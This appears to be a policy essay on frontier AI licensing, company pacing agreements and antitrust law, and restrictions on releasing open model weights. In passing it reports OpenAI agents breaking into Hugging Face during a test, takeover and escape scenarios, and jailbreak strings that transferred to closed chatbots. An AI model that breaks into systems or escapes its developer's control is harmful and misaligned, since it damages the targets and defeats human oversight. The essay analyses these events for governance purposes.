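In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman urged the US Senate to create "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", which could also revoke licences and enforce safety standards. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* quotes the proposal and adds that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said something similar soon afterwards. Critics suspected that companies already at the frontier wanted licensing to keep others from reaching it. The September 2026 proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that leading companies coordinate to slow down drew similar suspicion.

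### How a licence would work

A white paper of July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation*, also proposed licensing. Many of its authors had ties to OpenAI and Google or to organisations funded by those companies' investors, according to the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, whose *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) began as a critical review of the paper. Put together with Altman's proposal, the system would work roughly like this:

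1. The government decides which models need a licence. Altman spoke of a scale of capabilities, and OpenAI and others have suggested a threshold based on the computing power used in training.
2. Regulators write safety standards for developing and deploying those models.
3. A company that wants to build one applies for a licence and tests its model against the standards.
4. A licensing body grants or refuses permission. The white paper would have required a licence for deployment and "potentially the development" of a model.
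5. The body checks that the company goes on complying, and can withdraw the licence. To catch developers who never applied, it could make data centres report customers who use more than a set amount of computing power.

The white paper recommended testing before deployment because nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. It also proposed a milder alternative to licensing, a supervisory authority that would find and punish violations.

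The closest familiar comparison is the approval of new drugs. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, describe how a regulator requires a minimum set of experiments and makes approval depend on them. They doubt that a simple version would suit frontier AI, because regulators would struggle to define the product and what might go wrong is too uncertain to express in ordinary probabilities. Unlike a drug, which a company tests for a particular disease, a general-purpose model has no particular use to test it for.

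### The objection

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology. In November 2023 Mark Surman, the president of the Mozilla Foundation, warned senators that a restrictive licensing regime would turn a few dominant companies into "AI's gatekeepers". His submission, *AI Insight Forum* (Surman, 2023), links to Altman's testimony and the white paper. Mozilla has its own AI laboratory, so Surman was also speaking for a potential competitor.

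Critics of licensing argue that large companies can bear the cost and delay of getting a licence more easily than small ones can, so fewer companies would build frontier models. Outsiders would then have fewer models to examine, and thousands of products would share the same flaws. The remaining companies would gain power over their customers, public opinion and their own regulators. The critics also argue that licences would do little for safety, because people who ignore the law could train models anyway.

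The critics' argument has the form of a complete harm judgement, except that they favour different alternatives. Howard would regulate risky uses of AI instead of its development, and hold people who misuse it liable. Surman wanted binding rules, including for small companies and open-source developers. He is sceptical of rules that cover only applications, because some faults, such as bias, enter a model during training. A bill that satisfied him could therefore easily displease Howard. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted academics, companies and non-profits to build and evaluate state-of-the-art models.

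### Would fewer companies build frontier models?

The AI industry became concentrated without any licensing requirement. Training GPT-4 may have cost around $100 million, by Howard's figure, and few companies could spend that much on one model. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* describes a small oligopoly that controls the technologies other AI products depend on. The paper concludes that rules set in advance are likely to work better than antitrust cases brought afterwards. Concern about concentrated power can therefore be a reason to regulate AI companies more.

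The cost of an application is small next to $100 million, but delay and refusal are more serious obstacles. Howard points out that a newcomer would need permission before building a model as good as the best existing one, while the established companies were already selling theirs. How much this matters depends on details that neither Altman nor the critics supplied, such as how long a review would take and whether a rejected company could appeal.

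Supporters of regulation answer that a high threshold spares small developers. Altman's version covered only the most capable systems. A policy framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 applies only to makers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A start-up or a university would fall far below those figures. But a small company that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model would also escape a threshold based on company size. A threshold based on the model's abilities would cover that company, but it revives Howard's complaint because it would also apply to a newcomer just as it became a serious competitor.

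Some ethics advocates have also supported licensing. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth organisation that campaigns against AI's present harms, published a joint letter calling for tiered federal licensing. The most capable models would face the strictest scrutiny, and independent evaluators would check for bias and discrimination as well as catastrophic risks. The letter also proposed covering risky uses of narrower systems. That answers the complaint that licensing ignores present harms, but it would bring in many more companies, including small ones such as sellers of hiring software, and so make it harder to promise that small developers will be unaffected.

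Governments also have tools that interfere less with new companies entering the market. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha and colleagues (2024) assess licensing alongside disclosure, registration and auditing, and caution against a rush to heavy regulation. With registration, a government would know who is building a frontier model without having the power to decide who may build one.

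Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that governments could not enforce a licence, mainly because the cost of training is falling. The cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, and a fall of that size would bring GPT-4's training cost from $100 million to a little over $2 million. They estimate that Falcon, one of the best open models of the time, cost less than $1 million to train. That is true only at the lowest rental price they list; at the highest, it would have cost about $2.3 million, which many organisations could still afford. They argue that a government would need extraordinary surveillance powers to police them all.

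This argument is hard to reconcile with the claim about concentration, because licences that nobody can enforce can't keep many competitors out. The two claims can both be true only if law-abiding developers give up while criminals and hostile governments carry on. That could happen, but it is a narrower prediction than either claim alone, and it would need evidence about who would obey.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a licence for the most powerful models might gain "a few years". They treat this delay as a small benefit, but a safety advocate may see it as the whole purpose of a licence. Its value depends on how people would use the time. Amodei wants such time now, but thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to be worth studying for the dangers that concern him. On that view, Narayanan and Kapoor were right to place little value on the delay when they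 wrote, but the same delay might be much more valuable today.

### Scrutiny and power

The critics' claim about scrutiny is strong for models that outsiders can download. Surman gives the example of researchers who used open-source models to develop a test of safety filters, which then revealed a way to attack well-known commercial chatbots. A licence that stopped the publication of such models would have made that work harder. For closed models, licensing could instead increase scrutiny, because companies can otherwise refuse to let outsiders in, and a licence can require them to give independent testers access.

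Having fewer AI developers makes oversight easier only if regulators can keep up with them. A regulator can watch five companies more closely than five hundred, but critics reply that the five will be harder to resist. Howard argues that the companies would know far more about their models than any government trying to constrain them, and Surman says regulators would need much better funding and expertise.

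Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if every employer screens applicants with the same model, one bad score could shut a person out of every job. The danger is real, but frontier licences would have a limited effect on it. Software for sorting CVs doesn't need a frontier model, so its makers could still choose among many unlicensed models. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, thousands of products already relied on GPT-3.5, even though there was no licensing law.

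Howard's argument about power starts from the safety advocates' own premise that AI could become the most powerful technology in history. He thinks licensing will do only modest damage if AI stops improving. But if the premise is right, he argues, people with full access to the models will have an enormous advantage over those who can only type questions into a chatbot, because they can modify a model, study its internals and use it to build a better one. Everyone else who wants power will try to steal the model or get a job at the company or on the licensing board, which might become the most powerful body in the world. Howard fears that the resulting struggle could itself destroy society.

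Part of Howard's prediction has come true, since a leading company is using its models to build better ones. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models were writing most of the code added to its codebase. But this happened without a licensing law in force. Companies create the gap between insiders and customers by keeping their best models to themselves, and a licence would widen it only by blocking rivals who might have closed it.

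Howard's alternative, that governments should regulate only the use of models, has held up less well. He argued that developing a model cannot do harm because a model does nothing until someone uses it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal test, and one of the models involved was a research system that the company never intended to release. A test may count as use, but rules for AI in hospitals or banks would not have covered it. Howard also told readers "We have time", citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%.

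### Permission without a licensing law

In the summer of 2026 the United States had something close to a licensing system, though Congress had not passed one. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei called in early June for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Within days the government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the suspension lasted nearly three weeks. Officials then judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, and OpenAI had to delay its full release and divide access into restricted tiers. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes a government restricting and releasing models "with few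 rules or transparency".

Like the 2023 design, this arrangement required permission that could be withdrawn, but it had no published standards for a company to meet. It immediately hurt two of the largest developers, which is not what one would expect from the concentration argument. But a few weeks of restrictions are little evidence of long-run effects, and a large company can survive an unexplained suspension that would ruin a small one.

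The episode gives more support to Howard's worry about the people who control access. The Trump administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, so by June the company was in open conflict with the government whose permission it needed to sell its best products. Neither CNA nor Nolan reports that the conflict caused the suspension. But when officials decide without published criteria, outsiders can't easily tell a safety decision from a political one.

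On 16 October Politico reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Anthropic had quietly shown lawmakers its own draft bill. According to CNA's summary, the bill would require developers to test their frontier models, disclose the findings and submit to regular review by independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have to report it within 72 hours. The government could block a model only if it foreseeably and imminently threatened to do over $1 billion of damage or to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and only if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge, and no other agency could suspend a model.

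This draft would let a company go ahead unless a court stopped it, whereas a licensing law would make the company wait for government approval. If the draft keeps the size thresholds of Anthropic's June framework, small developers would have no duties under it. The gatekeeping objection therefore hardly applies. Capture remains a concern because the laboratories could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The draft would also override some state laws.

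The features that protect competitors also weaken the bill as a safety measure. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House of Representatives. *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) describes a company known for promoting safety that found itself on the defensive.

### From licences to agreements between companies

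AI companies could also agree to slow down without waiting for a regulator, but each one fears losing ground if it slows down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face breach, Altman said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to prepare.

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories published "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would require, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They were particularly concerned about AI systems that design their own successors.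 Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. A request for tools gives a company no immediate advantage over its rivals, so the concentration argument applies only weakly to this statement.

Amodei went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) he wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed that companies go on training models but take enough time to make them safe. His plan has three steps:

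- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

The agreement between companies caused most of the problems. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that such an agreement could set checkpoints. For example, a model that could exploit software flaws at a certain rate would have to pass certain alignment tests before its developer could continue. Companies could also limit the computing power they used for training, or their use of AI to improve AI. Amodei acknowledged in a footnote that some of this might need "government mediation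 or waivers of antitrust restrictions".

### The cartel objection

Three days later, in the left-leaning American magazine *The American Prospect*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) accused the companies of forming a cartel. Their article, *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already seemed to be putting "this cartelization" into practice by setting up an organisation to write their own standards. They described the mood after Jacob Coxon's resignation as mass panic, and thought the companies' enormous spending might be the real reason for a slowdown. They thought the government could use existing laws.

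Companies that agreed to slow AI development would resemble a cartel, except that they would restrict improvement instead of restricting output to raise prices. Each could spend less on research without fear that a rival would overtake it, and subscribers would keep paying for products that improved more slowly. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), an antitrust lawsuit filed in September accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow development, possibly harming paying subscribers, though the allegation is not evidence that they did so.

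A slowdown also favours whoever is ahead when it starts. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can produce a race to the bottom, but observes that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf grants for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern is genuine, but objects to who gets to decide. Amodei wrote that coordination would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He thinks this makes a slowdown practicable, because companies won't agree to ruin themselves. Someone worried about corporate power would see the same feature as a harm, because it lets the leading companies keep their advantage.

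The suspicion about motives is plausible, but outsiders can't settle it. It also matters less than it seems, because a company that wants to save money and one that fears a catastrophe might sign the same agreement, with the same effects on subscribers and safety. It would be more useful to know whether the agreement had an end date, whether newcomers could join on equal terms and whether someone independent decided when to slow down.

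Later in the essay, Amodei calls regulation of all US frontier companies "the most effective method of pacing", because it covers those that won't cooperate. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes this passage but is hostile to regulation too, predicting that it would strangle new companies. The article also questions the independence of METR, the evaluation group Amodei named, saying that it gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. METR says that it takes no money from AI companies.

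The Indian Express reports in *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, also complained of rules written "behind an antitrust waiver" by a small group of companies. Cohere would have to compete with whatever the group produced.

### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains how it would apply to a pause agreed between AI labs. Courts assess most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", whatever the justification. Agreements to restrict output are a standard example, and a joint pause in developing and releasing products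 looks very much like one.

Even a court that applied the rule of reason might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding. The association argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings and other unsafe work, but the court rejected this defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more generous where the danger is catastrophic and falls on people outside the market, but a company can't count on that, and it would owe three times the damages if it lost.

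The design of an agreement makes a large difference. Most of the following table comes from Felstead's account of a scheme in which a failed safety test triggers a pause. The row on technical warnings comes from Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

| Arrangement | What the companies commit to | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing technical warnings | Telling each other about attacks, flaws and defences | Low, if they leave out prices, output and plans |
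| Voluntary pauses | Nothing; each decides for itself | Little |
| Contracts with a shared auditor | Each lets the auditor test its models and trigger pauses | Easier to defend, but uncertain |
| Formal pause agreement | All stop similar work when one company's model fails | High; possibly illegal per se |
| Pause required by statute | Obeying the law | Largely disappears |

Companies will trust a pause only if it includes firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, but a plaintiff would use those same features to prove that an illegal agreement existed.

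Current and former officials have mostly said no exemption is necessary. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argued that existing laws already deal with dangerous or defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also saw no need for a waiver to let OpenAI, Anthropic and Google talk about safety.

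"Existing law is enough" has two meanings, which people in this dispute confuse. Khan means that regulators can already act against unsafe products. They can do so once a product is on sale, but that power wouldn't obviously let them limit how fast a company develops a model it keeps to itself. Kanter means that companies can already cooperate on safety. Officials compare this to a 2014 policy statement that allows companies to share information about cyberattacks, but Mondaq notes that the statement doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases. Neither argument shows that a binding slowdown would be legal. Critics who think such a slowdown would be a cartel have no reason to mind, but safety advocates who think it necessary can't rely on existing law to permit it.

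The scope of the request is also disputed. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. Critics fear an exemption for the slowdown itself, since a waiver for conversations would be hard to call a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for a slowdown exemption a "ruse", though they too want structured talks about safety.

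### Safeguards

Supporters of coordination have accepted that it needs limits. Anthropic has said that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who judges. Permanent outside evaluators who could publish their findings would let the public learn whether companies were using the time for safety work. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, also considers less restrictive cooperation, such as joint safety testing and pooled resources, which need not involve promising to hold products back. Lawyers advise companies to define a collaboration narrowly, keep commercial plans out of it, let each company make its own decisions and check whether the arrangement shuts anyone out. Those precautions would suit joint testing well, but a binding slowdown would violate the advice on independent decisions because its purpose is to stop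 companies from deciding alone.

Many antitrust specialists would prefer guidance from the agencies to an exemption. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to a panel of unnamed experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most of them opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Justice Department can issue a "business review letter" stating whether it intends to challenge a company's plan. The department can easily withdraw the letter if companies abuse it. But the letter doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so it would do little to protect a company from a class action by its own subscribers.

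Felstead's cleanest solution is for Congress to order frontier developers to stop when their models cross specified danger thresholds. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, and they would not need to meet privately to discuss how fast to develop AI. This would also answer much of the cartel objection, because elected lawmakers would set the pace. One of the Chamber's experts likewise rejected an exemption and recommended regulating AI in advance. Lawmakers would have to decide which companies the order covered, who ran the tests and how a newcomer could challenge a decision, and the large companies would lobby them on each point.

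## Limits on releasing model weights

Some safety advocates want to limit the release of the most capable models' weights, partly because they expect publication to hurt people and partly because a law that slows a few large AI developers achieves less if anyone can download a model almost as good as theirs. Many ethics advocates think such limits would themselves hurt people.

### What publishing the weights allows

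When a company keeps a model's weights private, customers use the model by sending requests to the company's computers. The company can watch for misuse, ban a customer, fix a fault for everyone at once or withdraw the model. When it publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power can copy them, run the model and train it further (fine-tuning). They need no permission, and the company can't see what they do.

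Publishing weights reveals less than publishing ordinary open-source software does. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the weights from the training code and the training data, any of which a developer can release without the others. A September 2026 survey by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, counted 16 notable open releases. None came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. So an artist who downloads a model still can't find out whether the developer trained it on their work, one of the disclosures DAIR wanted in 2023.

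Not everyone who downloads a model can run it. The files of Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends at least 64 specialised chips to serve it. A well-funded company or criminal group could rent them. Smaller models are much cheaper to use. Seger and colleagues estimated that Meta spent $1.7 million to $3.4 million training the largest version of Llama 2, and that anyone could rent the chips to run it for about $4 an hour.

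### The safety argument against release

Seger and colleagues made the fullest early case for withholding the weights of some models. Many of them worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, though one belonged to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. They thought open-sourcing had so far done much more good than harm, and that the models of 2023 were probably not yet capable enough to pose the most extreme risks. But they worried that the next few generations might help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid.

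They argue first that users can remove the safeguards from a released model. Some safeguards are separate filters, and a user could switch off the one in the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting a single line of code. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but fine-tuning can undo that training. Fine-tuning can also add dangerous abilities, although this takes more skill and suitable data. A company that offers fine-tuning on its own computers can inspect the data its customers supply, but nobody can inspect what happens on a private machine.

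Flaws also persist in existing copies of a published model, because the developer can release a corrected version but can't make people adopt it. Many people neglect updates even for ordinary software, where updating is in their interest. A safety update to an AI model often removes an ability, so anyone who wants that ability has a reason to keep the old version. Seger and colleagues apply this argument to bias as well as to catastrophic misuse, because every product built with a discriminatory model can inherit its bias. They also mention people using AI models to generate child sexual abuse material. An ethics advocate could therefore oppose some releases without holding any view on extinction risk.

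Developers who wrongly withhold a model's weights can publish them later, but they can't recall the copies once they release them. This is a good reason for caution about a single release. It is less decisive for policy, because a government that lets a few companies control the best AI for years may not be able to undo that either.

Supporters of openness reply that publication helps the people who fix flaws as well as those who exploit them. Seger and colleagues agree that this is usually true of software. To explain why AI may be different, they use a framework by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, which covers how easily attackers would have learned of a weakness anyway, how many people would help with the defence, whether a fix exists and how easily it spreads. Programmers can usually repair a software bug completely and send the repair out automatically. With AI, researchers often don't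 know why a model misbehaves, and their fixes tend to be partial. Seger and colleagues conclude that openness in AI favours attackers, but they call this conclusion "tentative".

A discovery from 2023 shows how hard it is to tell who gains from open weights. Researchers used the weights of two open models to find strings of characters that made chatbots answer forbidden questions. The strings also worked on GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, whose weights were private. Seger and colleagues count this as a danger of open weights, while Mozilla's Mark Surman used what appears to be the same research as an example of their benefits. They agree about what happened but disagree about whether companies could fix the weakness before many people abused it.

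Seger and colleagues wanted developers to assess risks before each release, including what a malicious user could do by fine-tuning, and governments to enforce safety measures when the stakes were high enough. They did not propose a ban on open weights. Developers of the riskiest models could release them in stages or give access to independently selected researchers and auditors. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes tiers of release, with full openness only when there is credible evidence that the risks can be reduced. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a lack of evidence would rule out full release.

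### The ethics argument against restriction

In October 2023 more than 1,800 people signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. They included Joy Buolamwini, Deborah Raji and Abeba Birhane, all known for research on bias in AI, as well as Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, and Arvind Narayanan. The signatories called the idea that only tight proprietary control can protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst", and warned that rushing into the wrong regulation could concentrate power.

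Employees of Meta, the French AI company Mistral and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also signed, and all three companies had a commercial interest in open models. The signatories said they held different views on how developers should manage and release such models. They rejected the view that closed models are the only safe course, but some may still have supported limits on release.

The ethics side made more specific requests in March 2024, a few months before open models became an issue in the fight over California's SB 1047. The US Commerce Department had asked for comments on open models. Nearly 50 signatories, including campaigners against housing discrimination, responded in a letter organised by Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group. According to Mozilla's summary (2024), they wanted the government to focus on how people apply AI systems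 and to avoid restricting the sharing of information about models.

The most important harm they feared was probably the loss of outside scrutiny. Independent researchers can study a closed model only on the company's terms, and the company may suspend their account or change the model halfway through a study. With the weights, they can test one fixed version as often as they like and examine its internal workings. Some of this research is about safety. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous abilities, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* cites work by AISI's own Model Transparency team as an example.

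How much scrutiny a restriction would prevent depends on what replaces open access. Selected auditors could do much of the technical work, but a tenants' group that suspects a letting agent's software of discrimination might not be selected. However, the tenants would learn little from downloading Llama if the agent uses a closed model. A law that opened closed models to auditors would then help them more than a right to publish weights.

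Ethics advocates also fear that these limits would leave people dependent on a few companies, a concern they share about licensing. Users can depend on open weights because nobody can raise the price of a copy they already have, alter it or take it away. This permanence is also why the release of a dangerous model is so worrying.

Restrictions could also prevent uses that serve the public. A legal aid office could run an open model on its own computers to keep clients' files in the building, and a university could adapt one to a language that large companies neglect. Such projects usually would not need the most powerful models, so a rule limited to those models would not affect most of them. But many would eventually be affected by a rule that covered all Chinese models or all models above a fixed threshold.

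### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

The signatories of the 2024 letter asked the government to look at marginal risk, the risk a released model adds beyond what existing tools allow. If a model only repeats instructions that anyone can find with a search engine, publishing it adds almost no risk. Mozilla cites research from Stanford and Princeton that found little evidence that open models create risks closed models don't. Such a finding is weaker than evidence that the added risk is small, especially for models that nobody has built yet.

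The result of a marginal-risk test depends heavily on the baseline. In an invented example, a country would suffer 100 serious cyberattacks a year without AI. Closed models, whose safeguards sometimes fail, raise the number to 120, and an already available open model raises it to 145. A developer now wants to publish a better model, which would raise it to 150. Officials have decided that the benefits of publication justify up to 10 extra attacks a year.

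| Baseline | Attacks a year at the baseline | Attacks the new model adds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 50 | Refuse |
| Closed models only | 120 | 30 | Refuse |
| Closed models and the existing open model | 145 | 5 | Allow |

The bottom row is the right comparison for a decision about this one model, because refusing permission will not remove the older open model from circulation. But officials who always use that baseline could approve releases one at a time that they would have rejected as a group. If six more developers each published a model that added 8 attacks a year, officials would approve every release, and the country would have 48 more attacks a year. Officials writing a rule for all future releases should compare the years ahead with and without the rule.

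The effect of refusing permission also depends on what other developers will do. If a foreign company is going to publish an equally good model in four months, a refusal prevents fewer than two attacks in the example. It also does less harm to legitimate users, who only have to wait four months. A marginal-risk test is fair only if officials measure benefits and risks against the same baseline.

### How far open models trail closed ones

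The delay before an open model matches a closed one shows how long a new ability stays behind a company's safeguards. Researchers usually measure this delay by finding when a closed model first reached an open model's score on a set of tests. Raschka (2026) does this for general ability in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* AISI does it for skill at cyberattacks, as does the research group Epoch AI on its page *Open-weight models*. Mozilla estimated how long open models take to match closed ones in the length of tasks they can complete.

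| Source | Date | What is compared | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro (best overall) | 93 days |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | General ability | Amazon Ergo (best American) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | 16 October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | 1 September 2026 | Length of tasks | Leading open models | About 4.4 months |
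| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |

Open models are about three months behind in general ability and probably about half a year behind in cyberattacks. AISI had measured a cyber gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. These figures depend on when models are released. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 29 days later it was 93 days behind because no better open model had come out.

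Test results may also make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months where the questions were public, but 8 to 10 months where they were private. A plausible explanation is that developers train on public questions, deliberately or not. Closed companies also have unreleased models, so open models are further behind the most capable AI in existence than any of these figures. The amount of progress in a month also varies. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put that model about six months behind, a smaller gap than its predecessors had, but added that "the months are denser now".

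The table has no figures for biological weapons, and AISI warns against using its cyber tests to draw conclusions about other abilities. The safety non-profit SaferAI tested models in both cyber and biology. It found that GLM-5.2 trailed two leading closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, by a few months in each field, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks and none of the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses.

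### Resilience or nonproliferation

If open models catch up within months, keeping weights private can only delay the spread of a dangerous ability unless every capable developer does it. Narayanan and Kapoor built a broader argument on this difficulty in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They contrast nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands, with resilience, which means preparing society to cope when the wrong people have it. They argue for resilience in these steps:

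1. Governments can't reliably stop others from building powerful models, for the same reasons that they couldn't enforce a licence.
2. A strategy of nonproliferation is brittle, because a single leak or an uncooperative country can defeat it.
3. Trying anyway would concentrate AI in a few companies, as licensing would.
4. Defences work better close to the damage. A model asked for a persuasive email can't know whether the user is a salesman or a fraudster, but an email provider can look at the links and the sender.
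5. Governments should therefore strengthen those defences, help defenders use AI, and pay for research and early warning.

Events in cybersecurity have given their view more support. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, told organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interprets the warning as an admission that governments can no longer restrict AI's offensive abilities to well-meaning people.

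Safety advocates reasonably reply that defenders need time. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as a preparation period, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers have similar models without safeguards. On this view, a six-month delay is part of resilience. In an October experiment by Epoch AI, the open model GLM-5.3 took security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users and turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Browser makers can respond by sending out fixes faster, and a few months is long enough to reorganise how they do that.

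Resilience is harder to achieve in biology. Anthropic's Dario Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. This is a serious objection to relying on resilience, but it also weakens the case for a short delay, because six months would not be enough time to prepare. If defence takes years, only a lasting, worldwide restriction on the most dangerous models would provide enough time. Narayanan and Kapoor think such a restriction is unenforceable, and so many companies already release capable models that it would probably at least be very difficult to enforce.

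Limits on release put the work on a few developers, whereas resilience relies on every hospital, school and small business to protect itself, including those with old computers and nobody to update them. People who care most about those already worst off should want to know who would pay to protect them.

### The dispute of July 2026

On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. The model nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), and the Trump administration considered action against open models. A White House official said Moonshot had copied abilities from Anthropic's Fable 5 by training on its answers, a method called distillation. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* notes that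 some experts doubted the official's claim.

British and American government testers found Kimi K3 less dangerous than the alarm suggested, though still worrying (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). They tested it on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The most serious possible result was running code of the model's choice, which Kimi K3 never managed and the best models managed on 20 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It did complete the whole attack in one of ten attempts, on a network with no active defenders.

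The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure what the models could do. Kimi K3's safeguards were still in place, but they did not stop it from attempting any of this. Marginal risk depends on how much more an attacker can get from Kimi K3 than from a closed model that sometimes refuses. Kimi K3, though weaker, may therefore add more risk than its scores imply.

American companies organised against restrictions within days. The Little Tech Association, a group of small technology firms, wrote to President Trump on 22 July that banning downloads would not stop Chinese open models from spreading. One member predicted that a ban would make hundreds of companies shut down immediately, according to Herald Business' *US startups push back against Trump on Chinese AI ban*. Two days after the letter, 25 companies and groups published "Open Weights and American AI Leadership".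 OpenAI and Google were absent at first (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*), but they soon joined. IT-Online's version has more than 70 signatories.

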